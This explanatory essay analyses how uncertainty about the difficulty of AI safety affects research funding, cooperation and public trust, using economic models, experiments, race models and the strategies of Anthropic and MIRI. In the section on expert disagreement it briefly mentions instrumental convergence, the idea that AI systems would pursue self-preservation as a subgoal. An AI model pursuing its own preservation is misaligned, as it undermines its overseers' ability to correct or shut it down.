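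Evidence about where the solution lies matters much more. If experts had good reason to think there was only a 5% chance that the solution would take between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years, doubling the effort would have a 1.5% chance of success. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is at most a fiftieth of the way to where it needs to be. If progress were proportional to effort, doubling the work done so far could not finish the job. Progress may not be proportional, since one good idea can save decades of work, but anyone who uses the 10% figure for interpretability has to explain why their guess is wrong.

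A fixed upper limit also makes failure oddly encouraging. After 500,000 researcher-years without success, the formula makes the next doubling certain to work. Cotton-Barratt discusses an alternative with no upper limit, the Pareto distribution, under which the chance of success from a doubling is the same however long the failure has lasted:

chance of success from doubling = 1 − 2^(−α)

The number α describes how quickly the probability falls as difficulty increases. With α = 0.15, the chance that doubling the work will solve the problem is again about 10%, and with α = 1 it is 50%. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating α from a broad class of problems that people have solved, but this would leave out the problems nobody has solved. The Pareto distribution also assumes that every problem has a solution. In the earlier example, suppose there was initially a 20% chance that no amount of work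 would make AI safe. After 1,000 researcher-years of failure, that chance would have risen to 25%, and the chance of success from doubling the work would be 7.5% instead of 10%.

### The value of information and of waiting

Research that doesn't solve a problem can still be worth doing if it changes a decision. Economists call this benefit the value of information. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which it cannot take back once people have downloaded them. Publishing gains 10 units if the model is harmless and loses 100 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 5%. On average, publishing gains 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 units, so it looks better than holding back, which gains nothing. With a perfect test, the developer would publish only a harmless model and gain 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 units on average. The test is therefore worth up to 5 units.

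The same test is worth nothing to a developer who is already certain of the answer, or who would release the system whatever the test showed. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a policy built around this kind of test. A regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a controlled trial. If it requires a trial, it uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the system or must withdraw it.

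When a decision is irreversible, there is extra value in keeping it open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed this idea for the environment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it with a tract of land that its owner can develop now, later or never. Development is permanent, and the owner learns how valuable it is only at the start of the second period. Analysts who replace the uncertain future benefit with its average undervalue waiting, and Fisher admits to having done this himself. The amount they miss is the option value:

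option value = average of the best choices after learning − best choice on today's averages

Suppose the developer would also gain 2 units by publishing now instead of after the test. Waiting is still better, because a developer who waits can decide after seeing the result, which is worth 9.5 units on average, while publishing now is worth 2 + 4.5 = 6.5. A developer who compared only today's averages would publish now, because publishing later would appear to be worth only 4.5. The option value is 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, so waiting is better unless publishing early would bring more than 5 extra units.

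Fisher stresses that delay has this value only because the decision maker learns by waiting. If nobody studies the model in the meantime, the developer loses 2 units and gains nothing. So option value is a weak argument for delay unless research continues during it.

People may also learn about harms mainly by using a technology. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that society can learn about the risks over time and finds that gradual adoption is best. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning in a technology that nobody can scale back. In its model, the best worst-case guarantee comes from a cap on how fast the technology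 may grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Bad legal advice from a chatbot shows up in use, and the chatbot's maker can correct it. People can't learn about a loss of control in the same way, because there may be no chance to correct it.

### Jones's estimate of optimal spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much spending on AI safety is justified. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

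In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk, which strikes or doesn't at the end of a fixed period. In the baseline case the period is ten years, and the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The person cares only about people now alive. His March 2025 draft gives an optimal spending of 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

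| Assumption changed from the baseline | Optimal spending per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% of GDP |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The period is 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one extra present population | 29.5% |

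Spending is lower than in the baseline when research is much less effective, because it isn't worth as much money, and also when research is much more effective, because less money is needed.

Jones then drew the uncertain inputs at random 10 million times, with the initial risk ranging from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs but zero in a third, mostly those with a small risk or ineffective research. Each run's optimum is for someone who knows the true inputs, so the 8.1% average isn't the same as the best spending for someone who doesn't know them.

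The draft also appears to undercount the cost, because its equation seems to compare ten years of risk reduction with one year of lost consumption. Jones puts average consumption at $56,000 a year, so giving up 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $88,000. The resulting reduction in risk, a third of a percentage point, is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. If the cost covers all ten years, optimal spending in the baseline case is zero, and 15.8% is optimal only if the initial risk is 10%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With the corrected arithmetic, these estimates would justify spending 8.3% or 15.8% of GDP a year. The researchers' estimates therefore still support very large spending, but the cautious 1% estimate, which was supposed to make the argument hard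 to resist, does not.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes work such as Jones's for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals differ from people's, would harm humans. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

### Failed approaches and partial progress

Cotton-Barratt's threshold model assumes that research accumulates toward a solution, so the 1,001st researcher-year builds on the first thousand. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models research as a search among approaches, some sound and some flawed. With enough work, a sound approach eventually succeeds, sooner if the problem is easy, but a flawed one never does.

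In Wu's model, an attempt can fail because the approach is unsound or because the problem is hard. Suppose an approach has an even chance of being sound and the problem has an even chance of being easy. A year's work on a sound approach succeeds half the time if the problem is easy and one time in ten if it is hard. After one failed year, the chance that the approach is sound falls from 50% to 41%, and the chance that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 56%. If researchers then learn from failures elsewhere that the problem is definitely hard, the first failure is weaker evidence against the approach they abandoned, and its chance of being sound rises to 47%.

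This is why Wu's ideal researcher alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. If she knew the problem's difficulty from the start, she would never return to an old approach. Some interpretability researchers have returned to studying single neurons, which may be an example of this alternation.

The argument for more research holds even if some of the work is wasted. If half of all work always goes to flawed approaches, doubling the total still doubles the useful work. The danger is that all the new money goes to one flawed approach. Wu also models an investor who pays an entrepreneur to solve a problem, and finds that the entrepreneur spends too long on each approach and tries too few new ones. If that applies to AI safety, doubling existing teams' budgets may give much less than a 10% chance of success, and funders should set some of the money aside for approaches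 nobody is trying.

The threshold model also assigns no value to partial progress, although a method that finds half of an AI model's faults is useful. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) instead treats safety knowledge as a stock, where each addition slightly lowers the monthly chance of catastrophe. If that is right, even someone who is certain that a complete solution needs a million researcher-years has a reason to fund the next thousand. However, knowledge gained on one model may not apply to the next, in which case the stock loses value. A partly reliable test can also do harm if it leads a developer to release a dangerous model that it would otherwise have held back.

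### When time runs out first

Doubling the effort can mean hiring twice as many people or letting the same people work for twice as long. The two aren't interchangeable when each experiment depends on the result of the last. By Amodei's 2025 estimates, extremely capable AI could arrive years before anyone understands how it works. If so, money helps only as far as it speeds up the research or slows AI development.

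Gan considers a case in which time is the limit. A company's AI advances from fully automating software engineering to outdoing top human experts at nearly every mental task. This takes 18 months at full speed, and the company will accept a delay of at most 12 more because it fears a rival will overtake it. A regulator has also capped the monthly chance of catastrophe. Without new safety knowledge, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. That takes at least 17.2 months, even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety. If safety research is little more than half as productive as Gan assumes, it takes the full 30 months and leaves no computing power for building the AI. If it is less productive still, the company cannot meet both the deadline and the cap. The numbers come from the judgements of the AI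 Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, not from measurements. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms.

A near deadline can strengthen the case for research. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, considers a problem whose difficulty and deadline are both unknown. If AI comes early, few people will have worked on its safety, so each extra person adds more. He asked colleagues to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the five decades after that. By their median estimates, the early case was 0.22 times as likely, current work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and it would receive ten times less work in total. Extra work aimed at the early case was therefore about three times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3).

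When he assumed instead that work today attracts more work later, the later case came out about one and a half times as valuable as the early one. His colleagues' estimates varied so much that switching from one person's to another's could have reversed the conclusion. He therefore thought improving the estimates might itself be worth the effort, which is another example of the value of information.

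Research also takes resources away from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a company that gives up 11.5% of the services its customers would have received during the period of rapid progress and uses the freed computing power for safety, mostly early on. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller.

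### Tiny chances of vast losses

An old objection to calculations like these is that they can justify anything if the possible loss is large enough. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of receiving it outweighs the money. The objection applies to Jones's model because, if someone counts all future generations and so values survival a million times as highly, optimal spending rises above 95% of all income.

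Supporters of more safety research can answer that their case doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. A 10% chance of solving the problem isn't tiny, and neither is a 5% or 10% risk of catastrophe, though the reliability of such risk estimates is disputed. When Jones counts only people now alive, optimal spending falls to zero if the initial risk is 0.1%. His model justifies extreme spending only if we also place an enormous value on future people.

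Any cut-off below which people ignore a chance should apply to the whole research effort's chance of preventing a catastrophe, not to one person's share of it. After 1,000 researcher-years, one more has a chance of about 1 in 7,000 of solving the problem. If everyone ignored chances that small, nobody would do the next 1,000 researcher-years of work, and the 10% chance that this work would solve the problem would be lost.

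If the overall chance really is around one in a billion, the calculation is of little use, because its answer depends on whether the chance is one in a billion or one in a trillion, and nobody can tell those apart. The research might also make matters worse, since legitimate safety work can make AI more capable, and a chance of harm that small is just as hard to estimate.

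## Whether admitting uncertainty makes people work harder or give up

Even if a problem of unknown difficulty deserves more research, people may not respond to the uncertainty by working harder. A researcher who hears that nobody knows how hard it is to make AI safe might decide to join in, or she might conclude that her work would be wasted. The most direct test would be to tell some researchers, chosen at random, that the difficulty is unknown, give others a definite figure, and compare how much work each group does. The closest existing studies concern chief executives, students playing climate games, readers of news articles and people paid to drink water, so applying their results to AI takes some care.

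### Effort and innovation by individuals

An uncertain reward can get more effort out of people than a certain one. In *The Motivating-Uncertainty Effect*, Shen, Fishbach and Hsee (2015) ran four studies with real rewards. In one, described in Chicago Booth's *Uncertainty Can Improve Motivation*, participants had two minutes to drink 1.4 litres of water. Some were offered $2 for finishing, while others were offered either $1 or $2, depending on a coin flip. More people finished when the reward was uncertain, even though it was worth $1.50 on average and could never be more than $2.

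Shen and colleagues attribute this to the excitement of finding out. The effect appeared only when people focused on the process of earning the reward, not on the reward itself. Shen, Hsee and Talloen (2018) later found that buyers were also more likely to repeat a purchase if its promotion was uncertain. The effect may be fragile, though. A student thesis, *The Motivating Uncertainty Effect*, found that people were willing to pay less when the reward was uncertain, and found no sign that focusing on the process mattered. One thesis is weak evidence against four published studies, but it is a reason not to rely on them heavily.

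Everyone in the water study knew they would earn at least a dollar if they finished, and that they would soon learn the exact amount. Someone who starts work on AI safety doesn't know whether any amount of effort will help, and may wait years to find out. The study is therefore little evidence of whether people will start working on AI safety. It is more relevant to daily research, such as an interpretability experiment where the researcher sees the result the same evening.

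Overconfidence might also keep people working on problems that a more realistic person would abandon, but this depends on the kind of overconfidence. Herz, Schunk and Zehnder (2014), in *How do judgmental overconfidence and overoptimism shape innovative activity?*, examined two kinds with a theoretical model and an experiment. They found that overoptimism, an inflated expectation of how well things will go, was associated with more innovation, while judgmental overconfidence, their term for overprecision, was associated with less.

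Suppose an engineer has ten months of work ahead. Her usual method yields 10 units a month, and a new method is equally likely to yield 4 or 14. If she tries the new method for a month, she will produce 9 units on average, 1 fewer than usual. But half the time she will learn that it yields 14, and gain 4 extra units in each of the other nine months, for an average gain of 18 units. An overprecise engineer who is sure that the new method yields between 8.5 and 9.5 thinks she has nothing to learn and never tries it. An overoptimistic engineer who expects it to yield 12 tries it immediately.

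If the same pattern holds in AI safety, people who are sure that the problem is hopeless, or that existing methods are good enough, will try too few new approaches. Admitting uncertainty should encourage them to try more. But hearing "we don't know whether this will work" also lowers the hopes of anyone who expected success, which should reduce innovation. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the listener believed beforehand.

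Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Galasso and Simcoe (2011). *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* measured chief executives' confidence by how they used their stock options, which are rights to buy company shares at a fixed price. An executive who keeps options she could use at a good profit is betting that the share price will keep rising. The sample covered 627 chief executives and 290 large US firms between 1980 and 1994, according to the University of Toronto Mississauga's *Overconfident CEOs boost innovation, study says*. The overconfident executives spent about 15% more on research and development, and their firms had 25–35% more patents, weighted by how often others cited them. The link was stronger in more competitive industries.

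The study didn't randomly assign overconfident executives to firms. Some may have kept their stock options because they knew about a promising invention, in which case the good research came first and their confidence was justified. The measure also captures optimism about a firm's prospects, which is different from overprecision, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that overprecision goes with less innovation. More importantly for AI, the patents covered inventions in general. An overconfident head of an AI company might well spend more on research, but the study is no reason to expect the money to go to safety rather than to more capable models.

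### Groups facing a threshold they cannot see

An executive can raise a research budget by herself, but other steps that might make AI safer, such as slowing its development, work only if several companies or countries take them. Economists have studied this problem with games about climate change, in which every player loses money if the group does too little.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, had 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany play such a game for real money in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 10 cheap chips (€0.10 each) and up to 10 expensive ones (€1 each). The chips represented cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15.

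In one version the threshold was exactly 150 chips, so a group in which everyone gave 15 was safe. In the others, a computerised wheel picked the threshold from a range centred on 150 after the students had contributed. The students knew the range in advance and could announce non-binding pledges before contributing.

When the threshold is known, a player earns more by cooperating if everyone else does. Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players have each given 15. If the tenth gives only 14, she keeps €1 but forgoes the €0.05 the chip would have paid her, a gain of €0.95. But the group is then one chip short, so she loses €15. Every other player faces the same choice, so each has a reason to trust the rest.

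When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, only 200 guarantee safety, so everyone has to give all 20. A player who gives 19 still gains €0.95 by keeping the last chip, and the chance of catastrophe rises by only one percentage point, which costs her €0.15 on average. She is better off keeping the chip, and the same reasoning applies to her next one and to everyone else's. But the group does worse, because each chip withheld saves one player €1 and costs the ten players €2 in total, €0.50 in lost payments and €1.50 in added risk.

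The cost of withholding a chip therefore depends on how wide the range is:

average cost to a player of withholding one chip = €15 / width of the range in chips

This equals the €0.95 gain when the range is 15.8 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would cooperate if the range was narrower and fail if it was wider, which is close to what happened.

| Threshold | Average cost to a player of withholding one chip | Results for the ten groups | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
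|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 | Eight avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | One had a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't create the same temptation. If the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, a player who takes her group below a known threshold still loses €15 on average to gain €0.95. Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that cooperation survived uncertainty about the damage but not uncertainty about the threshold's location. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* explains that when the threshold is known, nature in effect enforces the agreement.

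The students in the 2014 experiment knew the odds, but some players in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* did not, which is closer to what Frank Knight called uncertainty than to measurable risk. Every group succeeded when the threshold was known, and uncertainty hurt groups most when they didn't know the odds. Groups did better if their members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly.

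When people are unsure of an amount, they may also assume the one that suits them. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) describes experiments in which people shared a resource of uncertain size. The less certain they were, the more they tended to overestimate how much there was, and the more they took. Researchers have proposed optimism and self-interest, among other explanations. An AI developer that doesn't know how far it can safely go may be prone to the same error, even if it has no rival.

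Warning people about a danger can still help when its location is unknown. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups with an uncertain threshold cooperated less than groups with a precisely known one, but more than groups with no threshold.

For AI, the threshold might be the level of capability at which developers can no longer control a model. Nobody can place that level within a narrow range, so the games suggest that each developer will be tempted to go a little further than is good for everyone. The strength of that temptation also depends on the size of the loss. If the students had stood to lose €150 each, the dividing line would have been about 158 chips instead of 15.8, and full contributions could have been stable even with a range of 100–200. A developer who is convinced that losing control would kill everyone,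 himself included, has a strong reason to stop early. Doubts about the damage weaken that reason, because a developer who thinks the danger is probably imaginary expects a much smaller loss.

The students were also equals who couldn't sign a binding agreement or punish anyone for breaking a pledge. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to make countries comply. With similar enforcement, companies or countries could cooperate without first finding out where the threshold is.

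### Trust in people who admit uncertainty

A company that admits it doesn't understand its own models may worry that the public will stop believing anything it says. Scientists and officials have similar worries. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether such worries are justified in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the figure and read that there was some uncertainty and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

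On a seven-point scale, people who saw only the number rated their trust in it at 4.52 on average. Those who saw the range rated it at 4.31, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and those who read the verbal statement rated it at 3.51. The three groups rated their trust in the people who wrote the report at 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19 respectively. Across four experiments with 4,249 participants, the verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) and trust in the source by 0.21. A numerical range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and had almost no effect on trust in the source.

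Other results in the same series suggest that readers may not absorb what a range means. Halving or doubling the range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. People didn't notice the uncertainty when it was signalled only by the word "estimated". When the topic was migration, which divides British opinion, people's existing views affected how much they trusted the figures but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. A trial on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers gave a similar result to the laboratory experiments. Readers noticed when an unemployment rate of 3.9% came with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%, but didn't trust the figure any less.

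Statements about AI are often forecasts, and uncertainty about the future might reduce people's trust less than uncertainty about the present. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested both. They first asked 10,519 people in 12 countries about the share of people aged 70–80 with Covid-19 who needed hospital care. Giving a range of 10% to 34% around the figure of 17% lowered trust in the figure slightly or not at all, and did not affect trust in its source. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, ranges around projections of future deaths also did little harm to trust. Simply saying that there was uncertainty could lower trust in both the figure and the source. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another Covid-19 experiment in which a range for future deaths reduced people's trust in scientists generally.

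An AI company that says it doesn't fully understand its models is making the kind of statement that reduced trust the most in these experiments. It would probably lose less trust by saying that its tests had found between 40% and 70% of the faults its staff had planted. No such count exists for the chance of an AI catastrophe, and a company that invented a narrow range to sound more trustworthy would be claiming precision it doesn't have instead of being candid. The experiments also measured trust, not effort, and someone can trust an AI company more for admitting its ignorance and still do nothing about the danger.

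### Messages about AI risk

Researchers have tested several messages about AI on the public, but they mostly varied how near or severe the danger sounded rather than how certain the speaker was. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of 2,440 US adults that AI might transform work by 2026, and gave others a date of 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that the forecasts made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but barely changed their support for retraining programmes or a universal basic income. Earlier dates didn't increase support for action. According to ScienceBlog, the 2060 date caused more worry about losing jobs, perhaps because people found it easier to believe.

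Warnings of extinction have had limited effects too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk were the least effective at mobilising every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and children were the most effective. Campaign organisations took part in the work and had a practical interest in finding the most effective message. The fear that warnings of extinction distract people from AI's present problems seems unfounded, however. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that people who read about doomsday stayed just as concerned about those problems. Their three online experiments had more than 10,000 participants in the US and UK, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich.

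A longer discussion may change people's minds more than a paragraph on a screen, but it doesn't necessarily make them less confident. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk and two-sided conversation about AI. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. Their confidence in their estimates also rose, and it tended to rise more among people whose estimates rose more. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less. The audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group, so the event may affect other people differently. It is also hard to say whether the extra confidence was justified, since a discussion can make people feel better informed without making their estimates more accurate.

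Disagreement among AI experts can also reflect uneven knowledge of the arguments, not only shared ignorance. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two camps, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. A layperson who hears that "the experts disagree" may wrongly assume that they have all considered the same main arguments.

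### Races between developers

The students in the climate games lost money together but didn't compete for a prize. AI developers do. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down:

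score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The model also includes enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. When enmity is highest, a team gains only if it wins the race and avoids disaster.

Suppose that case has two teams, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose full safety. A team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, but one in ten of its wins would end in disaster. Its chance of a safe win would therefore fall from 50% to just over 49%.

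In the model, when each team knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level equal to half that capability, and the chance of disaster is 33%. A weak team takes more risk because it otherwise has little chance of winning, but a strong team also takes some because it doesn't know how strong its rival is.

If both teams know both capabilities, the chance of disaster rises to 42%. Suppose one team has a capability of 1.2 and the other 1.0. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, the other team could overtake it by setting its own just below 0.1. To rule this out, the leader must cut its safety to 0.2, the size of its lead, so that the other team couldn't win even with no safety. The leader then wins with an 80% chance of disaster. Two teams that learn they are exactly level would both abandon safety entirely. If one learns that it is ahead by more than 1, it can take no risk and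 still win.

A race can be dangerous even when the teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, so that cutting corners matters more relative to skill, the chance of disaster in that case is 50%. It rises to 67% when the teams know their own capabilities, and stays at 67% when they also know each other's.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager extended this work and found that better information can raise or lower the danger, depending on the race. The simple two-team case suggests why, since a developer takes more risk when it learns that its rival is close behind and can slow down when it learns that the rival is far behind. So the effect of publishing capabilities depends on how close the developers turn out to be.

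Real companies know a good deal about their own AI systems and publish test scores that let others compare them, so their situation is closer to the case of public information than to the safe case in which nobody knows anything. But the teams in the two models know exactly how much danger they create by cutting safety, and real developers don't. A developer that underestimates this danger will cut more than the models predict, even when it has a comfortable lead. A developer that admits it can't rule out disaster may therefore act more carefully than one that is sure its shortcuts are harmless. This is an inference from the models' logic, and neither model included a test of it on companies.

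### When uncertainty raises or lowers effort

Anyone deciding whether to do more about a shared danger has to consider how likely extra effort is to make the difference. Uncertainty can raise or lower that chance. In Cotton-Barratt's model of unknown difficulty, it raises the chance for a researcher who had thought AI safety hopeless or already solved. In a group game, it lowers the chance for a player who knows that her fifteenth chip will bring her group to the required 150. Once she learns that the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the chance that one chip decides the outcome falls from 100% to 1%.

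Effort also has to be able to change the outcome, and people have to believe that it can. The water drinkers knew that finishing would earn them money, so uncertainty about the amount could add excitement without making them fear they were wasting their time. People who are told "Nobody knows whether AI can be made safe" have no such assurance. The message might motivate them more if it came with a task whose result would reduce the uncertainty, such as testing whether a method can find faults that colleagues have planted in a model. This is a guess based on the studies of individuals, and researchers could test it with a simple randomised experiment on people choosing what to work on.

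Whether other people have to act also matters. When the threshold was between 100 and 200, an expensive chip was worth €0.20 to the player who bought it (€0.05 in payments and €0.15 in reduced risk) but €2 to the whole group. A self-interested player wouldn't pay €1 for it, but a charity or government that counted everyone's benefit would. Wide uncertainty about where the danger lies should therefore harm voluntary restraint among companies more than it harms research that one funder can pay for without anyone else's agreement.

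Reducing uncertainty can likewise help or harm, depending on what people learn. Developers who learn more precisely where the danger begins have a reason to stop short of it, but if they learn that they are level with a rival, they have a reason to hurry. A test of dangerous capabilities can give them both reasons, because it shows how close a model is to the danger and, if the developer publishes the score, how close the developer is to its rivals.

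## How confidence and doubt have steered AI safety research and its funding

A few organisations do much of the world's AI safety research, and several have explained in writing how their view of the problem's difficulty affected their choice of work. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) all acknowledged that nobody knew how to make very advanced AI safe. Anthropic divided its research among several approaches, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the problem, and MIRI turned from technical research to campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development.

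An organisation's stated beliefs may have led to these choices, or it may have made the choices first and found beliefs to justify them afterwards. The first explanation is more likely if the beliefs came before the spending, if the spending changed when the beliefs did, and especially if the organisation had to give something up to act on them.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In its 2023 statement, Anthropic divided the range of difficulty it planned for into three scenarios:

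| Scenario | What would be true | What Anthropic planned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce present harms and perhaps advise policymakers |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, then find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
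| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Gather evidence that safety methods won't work, and warn the world's institutions |

Anthropic focused mainly on the intermediate scenarios, where it thought research was most likely to change the outcome, and called its plan a "portfolio approach". At the easier end of that range, it expected to make progress by refining methods such as Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles. At the harder end, it thought interpretability might be the most promising approach.

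A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much such a plan depends on the odds of each scenario. Suppose $10 million of extra safety research would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points in the intermediate scenario and do nothing in the other two. The same money spent on public warnings would lower it by half a point in the intermediate scenario and by 3 points in the pessimistic one. The benefit of either is:

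benefit = sum over the scenarios of (probability of the scenario × reduction in risk)

A funder who gives the intermediate scenario a 50% chance and the pessimistic one 20% should fund research, which is worth 1 point on average, compared with 0.85 for warnings. If the chances are 15% and 80% instead, warnings are the better choice, at about 2.5 points compared with 0.3 for research. With these point values, research is better only if the intermediate scenario is more than twice as likely as the pessimistic one. Two organisations can therefore agree about what each kind of work achieves but fund different kinds because they disagree about how likely the scenarios are.

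Anthropic didn't publish its odds for the three scenarios or the share of its budget meant for each, so outsiders can't check whether its spending matched its beliefs. It did promise to act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it wasn't.

In the statement, Anthropic also defended building the most capable models, arguing that some dangers appear only in large models and some safety methods work only on them. That is a convenient belief for a company that sells such models. But Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it, which probably lost it customers. It began releasing Claude once the gap between its model and publicly available ones had narrowed. The delay suggests that Anthropic's beliefs had some influence on its actions, at least while acting on them required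 fairly little sacrifice.

According to the statement, Anthropic might devote its efforts in a "near-pessimistic" scenario to safety research and to halting AI progress in the meantime. Amodei's 2026 call for the industry to slow down is a step in that direction, though the company has kept building more capable models.

### MIRI's turn to advocacy

MIRI is a small nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, originally to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky had assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. He later decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to studying how to make such machines safe. In 2017 it began a new programme of engineering-heavy research. Soares reported in December 2020 that this had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as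 their main work.

In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it had made policy and public communication its priorities during 2023 because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and policymakers had taken warnings of extinction more seriously than it expected. Most of its researchers answered a poll that autumn on when AI would match people's general abilities, and their median estimate was nine years. MIRI thought its policy work was also very unlikely to succeed, but less unlikely than anything else it knew of. By May 2024, its communications strategy was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems) worldwide.

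Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, dissented in a footnote to the update. She thought research was what MIRI did best in the medium to long term, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader argued in the comments that the evidence for hopelessness was thin, because perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, and many of them had similar assumptions. Physicists had likewise searched for the ether for decades before Einstein showed they didn't need it. The commenter worried that widespread hopelessness would discourage people from trying.

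In the threshold model of a problem of unknown difficulty, 20 years of failure by a few people rules out only the lowest levels of difficulty. MIRI's pessimism about research is easier to defend as a judgement about how little time is left. Someone who thinks that a solution might take 50 years and that dangerous AI is nine years away can reasonably try to gain time without claiming that the problem can't be solved.

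Another commenter feared that if alignment research then appeared to make progress, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. A third replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it proves wrong.

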